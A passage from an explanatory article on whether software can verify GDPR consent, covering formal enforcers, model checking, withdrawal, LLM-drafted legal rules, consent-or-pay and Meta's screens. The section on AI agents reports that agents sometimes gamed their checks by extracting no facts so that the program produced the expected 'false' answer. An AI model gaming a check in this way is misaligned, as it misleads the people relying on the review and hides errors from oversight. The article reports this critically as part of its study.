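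As of May 2023, 66% of the GDPR violations listed in a public database involved articles that the system covers at least in part. Hublet, Basin and Krstić call this a rough estimate of the most their approach could cover. The figure is generous because it counts whole articles. A fine for consent that was not freely given would count under Article 7, although the enforcer handles only other parts of that article.

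### What a tool can check about a specification

Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić make four demands on any specification that translates law for an enforcer:

| Demand | Meaning | Who can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | An enforcer can make the policy hold at all times, if possible transparently | A tool |
| Instrumentable | The system really reports, blocks and triggers the events as stated | Technical experts |
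| Faithful | The policy is an acceptable interpretation of the law, and each event has a clear and precise meaning | Legal experts, in part together with technical experts |
| Understandable | Both groups can follow the policy after moderate training | Legal and technical experts |

A tool can check only the first demand. The researchers' tool, WhyEnf, takes a formula and a list of what the enforcer can block or trigger, and checks whether the formula belongs to a class that it can enforce. The result doesn't depend on what the law requires, so WhyEnf could also accept a policy that allowed the shop to use personal data only on Tuesdays.

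### An error that survived legal review

The most extensive translation of the GDPR into logic is DAPRECO, a collection of over 900 formulas by Livio Robaldo, Cesare Bartolini and colleagues. Its makers knew that it needed legal review. *An Interdisciplinary Methodology to Validate Formal Representations of Legal Text* (2018), by Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, points out that modelling a legal text in logic may already mean interpreting it. But few lawyers can read the formulas. *An Agile Approach to Validate a Formal Representation of the GDPR* (2019) describes a review method that the same three researchers developed to address this problem. Legal experts used it to evaluate a small part of DAPRECO.

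One of the provisions they examined was Article 7(1), the controller's duty to be able to demonstrate consent where processing is based on it. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić later translated DAPRECO into MFOTL with a program, and looked closely at this rule. Without its arguments and minor conditions, it reads:

ALWAYS ( Processing AND GiveConsent IMPLIES AbleToDemonstrate )

GiveConsent has no temporal operator, so the "if" part is true only when the person consents at the moment of the processing. Suppose Alice consents on Monday and the shop e-mails her on Tuesday. The consent and the e-mail don't happen at the same time, so the "if" part is false on both days and the shop never has to demonstrate anything. The formula removed the controller's duty in almost every real case, and a program that applied it would have reported no violations.

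The repair takes one word:

ALWAYS ( Processing AND ( ONCE GiveConsent ) IMPLIES AbleToDemonstrate )

Now the duty applies whenever the processing relies on consent given at any earlier time. Hublet and colleagues also changed the events. DAPRECO linked the processing to a purpose and the purpose to a consent, but the Article refers to processing based on consent, so they linked the two directly. They confirmed with WhyEnf that the new version is transparently enforceable if the enforcer can block processing.

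Hublet and colleagues suspect that the reviewers missed the error because nobody had written down what the events meant, and because DAPRECO's way of representing time was too complicated even for experts. They found many similar problems in DAPRECO's versions of Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17.

Their own study, however, involved no legal experts. It grew out of a master's thesis, and they call it preliminary. A lawyer might also have questioned the repaired formula. In the full version, the person gives her consent to the processor, a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf, although one would expect her to give it to the controller. The rule also has no effect if the log contains no consent, so a separate rule must catch that case. Finally, the system itself reports whether the controller can demonstrate consent. Orange România believed that it could, so it would presumably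 have reported that it could.

### Proving that the notice came first

A designer can also look for faults before the system runs. *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent* (Pardo and Le Métayer, 2024) does this with a model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds in every state a model of the system can reach. The model is based on PILOT, a language for privacy policies. A PILOT policy specifies a type of data, who may collect it, for what purposes and until when, and who the collector may pass it on to. In one example, the travel site flights.com may use a cookie for special offers until 21 December 2024.

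The user sets her own policy in advance instead of clicking on a banner. When she visits a website, it sends her browser a request with its policy. A program on her device compares the two policies and sends the data only if the website's is at least as strict as hers, meaning that it adds no purposes or recipients and does not extend the storage period.

Pardo and Le Métayer call one of the properties they check "informed consent". Before a controller receives a data item from its owner, the owner must have received a policy from that controller for this type of data. More formally, let ρ(c) be the set of items that controller c has received, each with its sender, and π(s) the set of policies stored on the device of data subject s. Then:

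if (s, i) ∈ ρ(c) and s is the owner of item i, then π(s) contains a policy from c that covers the type of i

The model checker confirmed the property and a second one, that a controller always holds the data under a policy at least as strict as the one the user set.

Both results also hold for two more detailed designs, because the researchers showed that everything these designs can do is also possible in the general model. One is the cookie system, and the other is for shopping centres that track visitors through their phones' Bluetooth signals. A visitor's phone downloads the tracking companies' policies from a public database. It then broadcasts its address together with the policy of a company whose terms she accepts, and other companies must discard the address. The visitor may never see any of these policies, since in the proof "the owner has received a policy" only means that the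 policy has reached her device.

The model was small, with one data subject, one data item, two controllers and three policies. Checking it took less than ten seconds on a modest virtual machine. With more people, data or policies, the number of states grows so fast that the check becomes impractical, a problem known as state explosion. Pardo and Le Métayer expect the result to hold for larger systems, since the handling of consent for one item doesn't affect another, but leave the proof to future work. They also treated every policy as permanently active, so the check did not test what happens when a storage period expires.

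They present the property as one of the necessary conditions for informed consent. In the notation introduced earlier, this is V → R, where V is valid consent and R is the arrival of the policy. A system that collects data before sending a policy cannot have informed consent. In one later sentence, though, they write that a person has given informed consent "iff" (if and only if) she received the policy first, which would also mean R → V. The proof doesn't support this stronger statement, because a person can receive a notice without understanding it.

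### Withdrawal and data already collected

PILOT's model covers requesting, sending and transferring data, but not withdrawing consent. *Consent verification monitoring* (Robol, Breaux and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on withdrawal and on what happens when an organisation changes its policy. It distinguishes when an organisation collects data from when it uses them. After a *non-retroactive* withdrawal, the organisation must stop collecting data but may go on using what it collected while the consent was in force. After a *retroactive* withdrawal, it must stop using the old data as well. Consent itself can also be non-retroactive, covering only data collected from then on, or retroactive, extending to older data. Each kind of consent can remain in force or end in either kind of withdrawal, which makes six scenarios.

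The shop collected Alice's address on Monday, while her consent was valid. It may keep writing to that address, and so may send Thursday's e-mail, if her withdrawal is non-retroactive but not if it is retroactive. The SINCE rule doesn't offer this choice and treats every withdrawal as retroactive, as Robol and colleagues themselves observe.

Robol and colleagues believe that the GDPR requires only the non-retroactive kind, which would let an organisation keep processing data it collected before the withdrawal. This is hard to reconcile with Article 7(3), which protects processing that took place before the withdrawal, because Thursday's e-mail came after it. Under Article 6, each new use needs its own legal basis, so without her consent the shop would have to find another. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased when they withdraw consent and no other legal basis remains.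 Arfelt and colleagues likewise take processing after a withdrawal to be illegal unless there are other grounds. A company using the framework by Robol and colleagues would therefore be safer with its retroactive setting.

The framework is more helpful when consents overlap. In one example, a user consents to the collection of her real-time location for advertising, and later consents separately to the collection of her driving routes, which are a type of location data. She then withdraws the first consent. Under the framework, the company must stop collecting her walking routes but may still collect her driving routes, because the second consent remains. This follows logically from her choices, but it might surprise a user who thinks she has turned off location tracking.

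In another example, a company has always used the word "location" for mobile network data and now wants to collect Bluetooth data too. If it widened the meaning of the word, it would also change the meaning of every consent and withdrawal in its records. Robol and colleagues instead have the company introduce a new, broader term and keep the old one for network data only. A user who had withdrawn her consent to "location" and then agreed to the Bluetooth data would share only the Bluetooth data.

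This system's logic treats missing information as unknown, not false, so a yes answer guarantees only that consent covers at least part of what the company wants to do. Programmers must therefore ask about the most specific type of data the company has. The system is also slow. In a simulation of a single user on a laptop, a day's update and checks took 2.7 seconds after 90 days of records and 6.7 seconds after a year. Robol and colleagues suggest checking once a day, but a daily check would often reveal an unlawful e-mail only after the shop had sent it.

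All these rules also depend on the withdrawal reaching the log. *Johnny Can’t Revoke Consent Either* (2024) reports in its abstract that no earlier study had examined how hard it is to revoke consent on websites, or whether websites store the revocation properly and pass it on.

### Letting language models draft the formulas

Writing formulas by hand takes time and requires people who know both law and logic. Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models can draft the formulas while humans check them.

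Zin, Wehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, used a customised version of ChatGPT-5 to turn the text of Article 6 into if-then rules and a draft program. Specialists then converted the draft into PROLEG, a programming language for legal reasoning that lists exceptions separately from the general rule. In a test case, a bank wanted to keep processing a customer's data after she withdrew her consent, and the finished program correctly classified this as unlawful.

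Legal experts compared the drafts with the GDPR and found several errors in the rules on consent. The model required consent to be free and withdrawable, but left out Article 7(2), which requires a request for consent to be in clear language and distinguishable from other matters. It also treated tied consent as never freely given, whereas the experts regard tying as a matter of degree. Finally, it omitted the words "inter alia" ("among other things"), which show that tying is only one of the circumstances to consider under Article 7(4). A program that applied this tying rule would reject some valid consents and overlook other kinds of pressure.

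*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents for part of the checking as well. One agent invented a legal case for a given article, wrote the rules as a tree of conditions and exceptions, and extracted the facts of the case. Four others scored the realism of the case, the form of the rules, the logic and the law, and returned comments for another attempt. A sample passed when its average score exceeded 70 out of 100.

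Of the 400 samples that passed, human annotators selected 120 that seemed especially clear and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert then reviewed. Each annotator worked on different samples, so nobody measured how often they would have agreed. The 120 were not chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often the agents make mistakes, but the bad cases show what kinds of mistakes can get past four automatic reviewers.

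One of them concerned Article 7. A fitness company asked for consent with two switches that were off by default, and customers could easily withdraw. It then planned to turn the advertising switch on by default, make withdrawal harder to find and keep only the time of each consent. The question was whether these changes were lawful. The agents' rules were suitable, but most of the facts they extracted described the old design, including that consent was off by default. With these facts, the program could reason validly at every step and still approve the pre-ticked consent that *Planet49* rules out.

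In another case, a manufacturer hired a medical service to examine its workers. The GDPR allows health professionals to process health data for such examinations. The agents did not treat the two organisations as separate controllers and applied this exception to the whole programme, which would have let the manufacturer's personnel department also use workers' anxiety scores and medication details. Nguyen and colleagues trace many of the errors to such decisions about what to represent, rather than to faulty logic. Humans made a similar error in DAPRECO's version of Article 7(1), where the formula was valid but left out the passage of time.

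The agents also sometimes manipulated the formalisation to get the expected answer. Their system, like Cosmic's logic program, counts a missing fact as false, so when the expected answer was "false", the agent responsible for the facts might extract none. Better models may make fewer unintentional mistakes, but a check that only compares the program's answer with the expected one would not catch this manipulation, so a human reviewer also has to read the facts.

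### The premise that the proof leaves open

An enforcer with the SINCE rule can guarantee that each use of Alice's data for offers follows a consent event with no withdrawal in between, unless the shop claims another legal basis. Concluding that each use follows *valid* consent also requires every consent event in the log to stand for valid consent, which the proof assumes. If that assumption is false, the enforcer can work perfectly and still allow unlawful processing. The Article 29 Working Party, predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, warns in its guidelines on consent that if the data subject has no real control, consent is an invalid basis for processing and the processing is unlawful.

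Arfelt and colleagues list Article 7(1), (2) and (4) among the provisions that do not directly describe a system's actions, so the right to withdraw consent in Article 7(3) is the only part of Article 7 that their formulas cover. For duties that concern the content of messages, they propose that people check samples of the messages while software checks that each one was sent when it should have been.

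Different systems count different things as a consent event. At the Dreyer Foundation, it was the arrival of a form that applicants could not submit without ticking a box. In *Enforcing the GDPR*, a browser extension creates the event from the user's saved settings each time she enters data. Whether either event is a free and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes is a legal question, and terms like "freely given" are hard to define as exactly as a log entry requires. If Planet49 had logged an event for every ticked cookie box, a box ticked in advance would have produced the same entry as one the user ticked herself, and an enforcer would have allowed the tracking in both cases.

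## Can software tell whether consent was freely given?

Entrants in Planet49's lottery had to tick the marketing box to take part. Cosmic would have found an unticked checkbox with a stated purpose, and an enforcer would have found a consent event in the log. But whether the entrants agreed freely also depends on what they would have lost by leaving the box unticked.

The main criteria for free consent in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) come from the GDPR: detriment, tying, separate choices for separate purposes, and imbalance of power. The board adds that refusing must not be harder than consenting. A controller has to satisfy every criterion, so if a shop lets customers have an account without the offers but charges them more for it, their consent may still not be free.

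### Where the evidence lies

| Part of "freely given" | On the screen | Elsewhere in the system | Outside the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real option to refuse | Buttons, steps and wording for each choice | Whether the system respects a refusal | Pressure from other people |
| No detriment | A fee, or a notice that refusal ends access | Features or quality that change after a refusal | What the person loses along with the service |
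| No tying | Whether the form works with the box left empty | Which data the service uses to function | What the contract is for |
| Separate choices | One control for each purpose | Whether each control governs only its own purpose | What counts as a single purpose |
| No clear imbalance | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Market position, employment, dependence on the service |

Software can find some kinds of detriment. A tester could open two accounts with the same service, accept tracking in one and refuse it in the other, and compare what each account can do. This would reveal a missing feature, a slower page or a fee, but not most of the losses the EDPB describes. Parents may depend on a platform for news of their children's activities. Job seekers may miss openings on a professional network, and someone who has published videos for years may lose both the collection and the audience.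 These losses tend to be greater when a service was free for everyone at first and introduced the choice later, because users have already built up contacts and content.

An imbalance of power is even harder to detect. Suppose a small gardening forum copied a dominant social network's consent screen and all the software behind it. A program that examined only the software would give the same answer for both. The legal answers could differ, because the gardeners can easily move to another forum, while the network's users may have no other way to reach their friends. No test of the software alone can therefore settle this part of free consent.

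The missing evidence is partly economic. The EDPB suggests that platforms borrow methods from competition law by defining the relevant market, measuring the company's share of it and looking at how easily rivals could enter. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU (2023) ruled that users of a dominant social network can still give valid consent, although dominance is "an important factor" in judging whether they did so freely, and the operator has to prove that they did. The EDPB adds that a clear imbalance can exist without dominance if users see no realistic alternative. A program could calculate a market share once someone had defined the market, but no particular share makes consent valid or invalid.

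Imbalances of power are clearest with employers and public authorities. The EDPB accepts consent under such an imbalance only in exceptional circumstances, and the controller must show that refusing has no adverse consequences at all. An employer would therefore need evidence of how managers treat staff who refuse, which the consent form doesn't contain.

### What Cosmic's rules keep of the legal text

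Li and colleagues set each of Cosmic's nine rules beside the legal sentence it is meant to express. Five of the rules draw on sentences about free or affirmative choice:

| Cited legal sentence, in short | Rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Consent is invalid without a real choice (British guidance, recital 42) | P₁: the text names an action and a purpose, and the form has a matching control. P₂: a selectable element, such as a checkbox, stands for agreement | Whether a person can decline and still get the service |
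| Consent needs a positive action, and implied methods must be obvious and necessary (British guidance) | P₃: submitting the form counts as consent if the form has only one purpose | Whether visitors realise that submitting means agreeing |
| Consent should be separate from other terms, with separate options (Article 7(4), recital 43) | P₄: each control serves one purpose | Whether the service depends on consent to data use that it doesn't need |
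| Consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment (recital 42) | P₅: the form mentions withdrawal | Refusal, detriment, and whether withdrawal works |

P₁, P₂ and P₃ are alternatives. In the notation used earlier, with ¬ for "not", Cosmic reports a lack of genuine choice about purpose P when:

Purpose(_, P), ¬( P₁(_, P, _) ; P₂(_, P, _) ; P₃(P, _) )

In words, the form states a purpose, but none of the three rules recognises a way of agreeing to it. The test looks for a way to agree and does not examine how a person can refuse, which is what free choice mostly depends on.

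One example from Li and colleagues is a form for booking a product demonstration at 6sense.com. Text at the bottom says the company may occasionally send visitors marketing, and they have no way to decline it. The researchers count this as a lack of genuine choice. Suppose the company changed the text to "By clicking Submit, you agree to receive marketing e-mails." The sentence now names an action and a purpose, and the form has the matching button, so P₁ holds and the violation disappears. But visitors still can't book a demonstration without accepting the e-mails. The new form would violate P₄ only if Cosmic also linked the demonstration to the same button as a second purpose.

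Planet49's marketing box would satisfy P₂ for a similar reason, since a checkbox that people must tick is still a checkbox. Cosmic could do better here, because it already records whether a form marks a field as required. None of the nine rules uses this information. A rule against tying might look like this:

Tied(E) ⇐ P₂(_, P, E), Required(E), ¬Needed(P)

Element E ties consent to the service if it asks for consent to purpose P, the visitor has to select it, and the contract doesn't need P. The second condition is usually visible in the page's code, but some sites reject an incomplete form only after the visitor sends it, so a tester would have to submit one to find out. The third is a legal question. In the Meta case, the CJEU accepted data use as necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable, so that the contract's main subject matter cannot be achieved without it.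 Applying this test requires deciding what the contract is for. Planet49 could have argued that entrants were exchanging their addresses for a chance to win, which would make the advertising part of the bargain. Even a correct finding of tying would not by itself make the consent invalid.

The largest loss is in P₅. The text cited beside it, from Recital 42, is about people who cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment", but no rule tests for detriment. P₅(True) ⇐ Withdraw(_, _) holds as soon as any text on the form mentions any method of withdrawing. A form that says "You can withdraw at any time, and we will then close your account" would pass, even though closing the account is the kind of detriment the recital is meant to prevent. P₅ is a much better expression of another requirement that Li and colleagues cite, that people must know they can withdraw, and their list of violations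 puts P₅ under "specific and informed".

This explains why the audit contains so little about free choice. In the sample of 150 forms, the human annotators and Cosmic each found one form without a genuine choice. Both were looking for forms that gave visitors no recognisable way to agree, so the figure doesn't show how many visitors could have refused without losing what they came for.

### Counting the steps to refuse

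Regulators have made one part of free choice countable by comparing the effort of refusing with the effort of accepting. In December 2021, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors to their sites could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. California's privacy regulations contain a similar rule, called "symmetry in choice", under which the path to the more protective option must not be longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the path to the less protective one. In March 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency announced that Honda would pay $632,500 for several violations, including a cookie tool that took two steps to opt out of tracking and one to opt back in.

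The number of steps is easy to define. A banner can be represented as a graph in which each screen is a point and each click is a line from one screen to the next. If a is the fewest clicks from the first screen to full acceptance, and r is the fewest to full refusal, the rule is r ≤ a. The banners in the French cases failed because a was 1 and r was greater than 1. A program that can recognise full acceptance and full refusal can find the shortest path to each and compare them.

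A banner can pass this test and still steer people, for example with a much brighter "accept" button or text that presents refusal as a mistake. Santos and colleagues left this wider kind of balance (R13) to the inspector. California's phrase "more difficult" also covers more than the number of clicks.

Experiments can measure how much the extra clicks affect consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested eight common banner designs in a field experiment with 40 participants. Removing the reject button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the page or appeared as a banner made no difference.

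Forty people is a small sample, but the effect of the missing button is large. It corresponds to about 22 more consents per 100 decisions, which came from the banner's design and not from any change in what people thought of tracking. The log can't show which consents these were, and the legal test applies to each person's consent, not to the average. The experiment also doesn't give an acceptance rate that would count as free. If nine in ten visitors accept on a banner with two equal buttons, they may not mind the tracking, they may be in a hurry, or they may fear that the site won't work properly if they refuse.

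A controller could still use such experiments as evidence that consent was free. If a trial with equally prominent choices produced the same result as the controller's own design, that would support its case. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), a report by the European consumer federation BEUC, criticises Meta for offering no proof that it had tested its consent screens for neutrality.

Counting clicks doesn't work as a test when refusing costs money. The EDPB notes that people can often consent with a single action, while refusing may involve a longer payment process, which may itself require more personal data. The rule r ≤ a would therefore rule out almost every paid alternative, whatever the price, which is stricter than the law.

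### Tracking or a fee

Under a *consent-or-pay* model, people can use a service if they either agree to tracking for advertising or pay a fee. In 2019, the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. In its Meta judgment on the dispute, the CJEU allowed the company to rely on contract or legitimate interest for such processing only under strict conditions, which made consent more important. As the EDPB reports, the court also held that users must be free to refuse processing that the contract doesn't need without giving up the service entirely. The operator must therefore offer them an equivalent alternative without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The legal debate about consent-or-pay centres on those words.

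In November 2023, Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying a monthly subscription for a version without ads. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg data protection authorities then asked the EDPB when consent is valid under such a model, and the board answered in April 2024. It accepted that the judgment doesn't prohibit consent-or-pay in principle, but concluded that large online platforms will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if users can only choose between tracking and paying.

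The EDPB prefers that platforms offer a third version, free of charge and without advertising based on people's behaviour. It could show ads that match the content of the page or topics the user has picked. Platforms have no duty to offer this version, but the board treats it as a particularly important factor in deciding whether users had a real choice. A similar service from another company doesn't count as an alternative, because people's freedom would then depend on what competitors happened to offer. The version without behavioural advertising must also leave out the tracking that feeds such advertising, so a platform can't just stop showing targeted ads while still collecting data for them.

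Platforms can argue that anyone who dislikes both options can leave, but the EDPB answers that leaving isn't realistic for everyone, for the reasons it gives under detriment and imbalance. A better argument for the platforms is that a service costs money to run. If users refuse the advertising that pays for it, the operator has to earn the money some other way, and the CJEU expressly mentioned a fee. The EDPB itself accepts that businesses may set their own prices and needn't provide services for free.

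The advertising industry also objects to how the board reached its position. Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPBs ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024) argues that the board imposed restrictions through a non-binding text, based on an unprecedented reading of the law and a misunderstanding of digital advertising. The association says the board acted with unusual haste and consulted none of the affected businesses. It also reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner publicly distanced himself from the opinion, although his authority was one of the three that requested it.

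The point about legal force is correct, but it doesn't make a choice between two options lawful. The judgment that mentions a fee also requires an equivalent alternative and puts the burden of proof on the operator. The EDPB also has a principled reason for caution. Data protection is a fundamental right, and if people have to pay to keep their data private, that right may become available only to those who can afford it.

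The opinion covers only large online platforms, not newspapers and other smaller publishers. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* reports that the board planned further guidelines on consent-or-pay, with input from the businesses and groups concerned. Contentpass (2025), which sells a consent-or-pay system to publishers and so has an interest in the outcome, complained in October 2025 that most European publishers still faced untenable uncertainty. In June 2026, the board's list of its documents on consent, EDPB's *Consent*, still included nothing on these models newer than the April 2024 opinion.

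### Could a program recognise an appropriate fee?

To code the rule "a fee is allowed if it is appropriate", a developer would have to deal with two questions that the EDPB separates: whether any fee is appropriate for the service and, if so, how much. The English judgment introduces the fee with "if necessary", but the French "le cas échéant" and the equivalent German expression are closer to "where applicable". The board therefore doesn't require proof that a fee is strictly necessary, but it expects circumstances that justify one. It gives no figure for the amount and calls for a decision in each case.

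The simplest threshold would be a fixed cap:

fee ≤ €5 a month

A program could easily check whether a fee is within the €5 cap. But €5 is trivial for some people and a reason to accept tracking for others, and someone who reads ten newspapers online might have to pay it ten times. The cap also doesn't account for how much a person depends on the service, which matters for detriment. The same fee might leave people free to refuse tracking on a recipe site but not on the network where their employer posts the work schedule.

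Another possibility is to limit the fee to the income that the company loses when a user refuses:

fee ≤ advertising income per user with tracking − advertising income per user without it

An auditor with access to the accounts could calculate this, and the result would fit the argument that services need funding. The formula would also prevent a company from setting a high fee merely to push people towards tracking. But it describes the company's finances, while the legal question is whether the fee pushes users to consent. It would also let the companies that earn the most from tracking charge users the most for refusing it.

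A regulator could still adopt either formula as a presumption, for example that a fee above the cap is inappropriate unless the company proves otherwise. Software could then flag the fees that need a closer look. The regulator would have to choose the number itself, because neither the judgment nor the opinion contains one.

For now, software can check only the paperwork. The EDPB expects controllers to document why they consider a fee appropriate, and data protection authorities can review that assessment. A program could confirm that the document exists and that the company updated it when the price changed. The data protection authority still has to judge the reasons, though it may consult competition and consumer authorities.

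### Meta's third option

The European Commission challenged Meta's model without having to decide what a fair price would be. It used the *Digital Markets Act* (DMA), an EU law for very large technology companies, called gatekeepers. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper needs consent that meets the GDPR's conditions before it uses personal data from third parties for advertising. It must also offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to people who refuse. Recital 37 of the DMA rules out a lower-quality version unless the loss of quality results directly from not having the data.

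The Current, an advertising trade publication, reports that in June 2024 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that the choice Meta gave users between two options broke the DMA. It also reports that Meta lowered its subscription price and added a free version with less personalised ads that November, and that the Commission fined Meta €200 million for the original model in April 2025. After further talks, the Commission announced in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) that users would get an effective choice between full and limited personalisation from January 2026. The Commission called this the first such choice on Meta's networks, although BEUC had already found a less personalised option in Meta's November 2024 screens.

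Software can easily check that a third option exists, but Meta's screens illustrate why this does little to show that consent was freely given. BEUC tested the new screens in January 2026. They first ask users to choose between paying for no ads and using the service free with ads. Only those who choose ads later see the less personalised version, so someone could pay without ever learning about it. BEUC also thinks the personalised version is probably preselected for many users, because Meta carried over settings from the earlier screens. Those screens told users they were "all set" before they reached the choice between the two kinds of ads. BEUC infers that most people stopped there, which is plausible, but it has no figures on how many did.

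Software could test several of these complaints. It could record on which screen each option first appears, whether one is preselected, and how many clicks separate them. To check the complaint about interruptions, a tester with two accounts could count the breaks that pause browsing for users who choose less personalised ads. The count can't settle whether the breaks make the less personalised version legally unequal. BEUC argues that missing data doesn't force Meta to interrupt anyone. Meta could respond that less personalised ads earn less, so it has to show them more insistently. Whether lost income is a "direct consequence" of missing data, in the sense of the DMA's recital, is a question of interpretation.

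The Commission and the EDPB have proposed a stricter test. Digital Watch's *Public consultation* reports that their draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together cast doubt on "pay or accept" models. BEUC quotes the guidelines as requiring that the alternative "should not differ, in terms of performance, experience and conditions of access". Performance can be measured, and a fee is a condition of access. On a literal reading, a gatekeeper could no longer offer a paid version as its only alternative to tracking, and a program could enforce this by checking that the price is zero. Someone would still have to judge which differences in "experience" matter.

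The Commission has said that it will collect evidence on how many people choose Meta's new option. If only 3% do, Meta could argue that most people prefer personalised ads, while BEUC could argue that the screens steer people away from the alternative. It would help to run a trial that showed similar users the same options with equal prominence and neutral wording. If 30% then chose the new option, the screens would account for most of the difference between the two results. If the share stayed at 3%, Meta would have a stronger case, but the trial still couldn't show whether people who accepted tracking felt able to leave the network.

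## Can software tell whether consent was informed and specific?

A customer who is free to refuse still has to know what she would be agreeing to. When Alice ticks the shop's box for offers, "informed" could mean that the form contained the necessary information, that an ordinary customer could have understood it, or that Alice herself understood it. A form can meet the first condition and fail the other two.

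### Which sense the law asks for

The GDPR requires a notice to identify at least the controller and the purposes, in clear and plain language. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that in *Planet49* the CJEU required information about cookies to be "clearly comprehensible and sufficiently detailed" for users to understand how the cookies work.

The law is less clear about what Alice must understand. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) read the GDPR as requiring awareness and proof that the person agreed, but not proof that they understood particular terms. Yet in *Orange România* the CJEU wanted some sign of understanding, not only a signature. The two positions are compatible if a controller needs better evidence of understanding than a signature but doesn't have to test every customer.

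| Sense of "informed" | Does the law require it? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The information was present | Yes | Software or an inspector reads the form |
| An ordinary person could understand it | Yes | User study, with readability scores as a rough guide |
| This person understood it | Not as a general rule, but it can matter as evidence | Questions to each person before she agrees |

Most existing tools test only the first sense. Pardo and Le Métayer's model checker proved that a notice had reached the person's device, which is slightly different. Santos, Bielova and Matte left the second sense (R17 to R19) to user studies.

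### Checking that the information is there

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* require a request for consent to give the controller's identity, the purpose of each operation, the type of data and the right to withdraw. Where relevant, the request must also mention automated decisions and the risks of sending data to countries without adequate protection. The board's short summary for organisations, *Consent under GDPR* (2026), gives only the first four items.

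Software such as Cosmic can look for most of these, but a tool that required everything the GDPR obliges controllers to tell people would reject some valid consents. For example, controllers must tell people how to contact their data protection officer. The board describes a company that leaves this contact out of the first layer of its notice and still obtains informed consent.

According to the board, if the controller's name or the purpose appears only on a deeper page, the controller will find it hard to show that consent was informed unless it can prove that the person who consented opened that page. The controller can use a log to prove that the person opened the page, but not that they read it.

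A presence test also doesn't check whether the information is true. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites an automated study of 97,000 EU websites, which found that 65.4% of the sites with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor had refused. A banner on such a site could contain every required item and still mislead visitors.

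*Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, by Santos, Rossi and colleagues, is mainly about the wording of banners. The researchers collected about 1,300 banners from popular English-language websites in March 2020 and hand-annotated a random sample of 407. The team, which had expertise in law, linguistics, computer science and design, practised on 150 banners until its members agreed well enough (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They read only the first screen of each banner because many users never go further.

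One banner in five stated no purpose. Of the banners that stated one, 61% mentioned improving the user's experience, 33% analytics, 27% advertising and 8% profiling. The researchers found misleading statements in 42% of banners, and 30% used positive framing, such as the promise of the "best possible" web experience. Only 9% contained technical jargon. Overall, 89% broke at least one of six requirements that the researchers drew from the law and regulators' guidance.

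That total depends on a strict reading of the law, because the team counted positive framing as a breach of both free and informed consent. A court might tolerate some positive framing. The share of banners that state no purpose is firmer evidence of a defect, because recital 42 includes the purpose in the minimum information people need for informed consent.

### Readability scores

To test the second sense, someone has to decide who the ordinary reader is. Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), information is intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. According to *What's new in WP29's final guidelines on transparency*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the regulators first told controllers to find out that average member's level of understanding. In the revised version,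 the regulators dropped this step and expect controllers to rely on what they know about the people whose data they collect.

Readability formulas avoid the question by measuring the text alone. A common one, the Flesch Reading Ease score, uses the length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. "We keep your data" and "We sell your data" both score 97, because each has four words and five syllables. The formula helps find sentences that hardly anyone could follow, but it does not measure meaning.

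*Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) applied readability formulas to the advertising industry's Transparency and Consent Framework, which has eleven standard purposes, each with an official "user-friendly description". The description for audience statistics scored −17 on the Flesch scale, and a plain-language rewrite scored 50.

The team then used OpenAI's o3, a language model, to match the first-screen text of 181 cookie banners to the standard purposes, and a script replaced each text with the plain descriptions of those purposes. The new version had a worse Flesch score than the original in only 13 cases. On another scale, one original banner had a perfect 100. It told visitors that the site used cookies and that they should read the privacy policy, but it gave no purpose for the cookies. It also treated continued browsing as consent, which *Planet49* rules out.

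The rewritten banners may be easy to read but false, because most of the originals were so vague that the model had to guess what they meant. When a banner mentioned personalised advertising, for instance, the model assumed that the site built profiles of its visitors. Bećirović and colleagues did not test the original or rewritten banners on users, and they recommend doing so next.

### Asking the readers

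Ma and colleagues asked 293 American parents of children aged three to eight to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the app's privacy policy, which was more than a thousand words long, in one of six randomly assigned designs. The parents then answered six multiple-choice questions from memory. The pass mark was 80%, so they needed at least five correct answers.

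| Design | Passed at first attempt | Median time on the policy | Felt the process was a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlights and short explanations | 20.8% | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then seven timed slides | 41.7% | 70 seconds | 31.2% |
| Highlights in six timed sections | 30.6% | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
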